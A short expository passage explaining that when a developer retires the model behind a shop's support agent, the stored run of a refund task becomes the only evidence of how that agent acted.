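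The agent may also become unavailable. If the developer retires the model behind the shop's support agent, nobody can re-run the refund task with the same agent, however carefully the shop recorded its settings. The stored run is then the only evidence of how that agent handled the refund.
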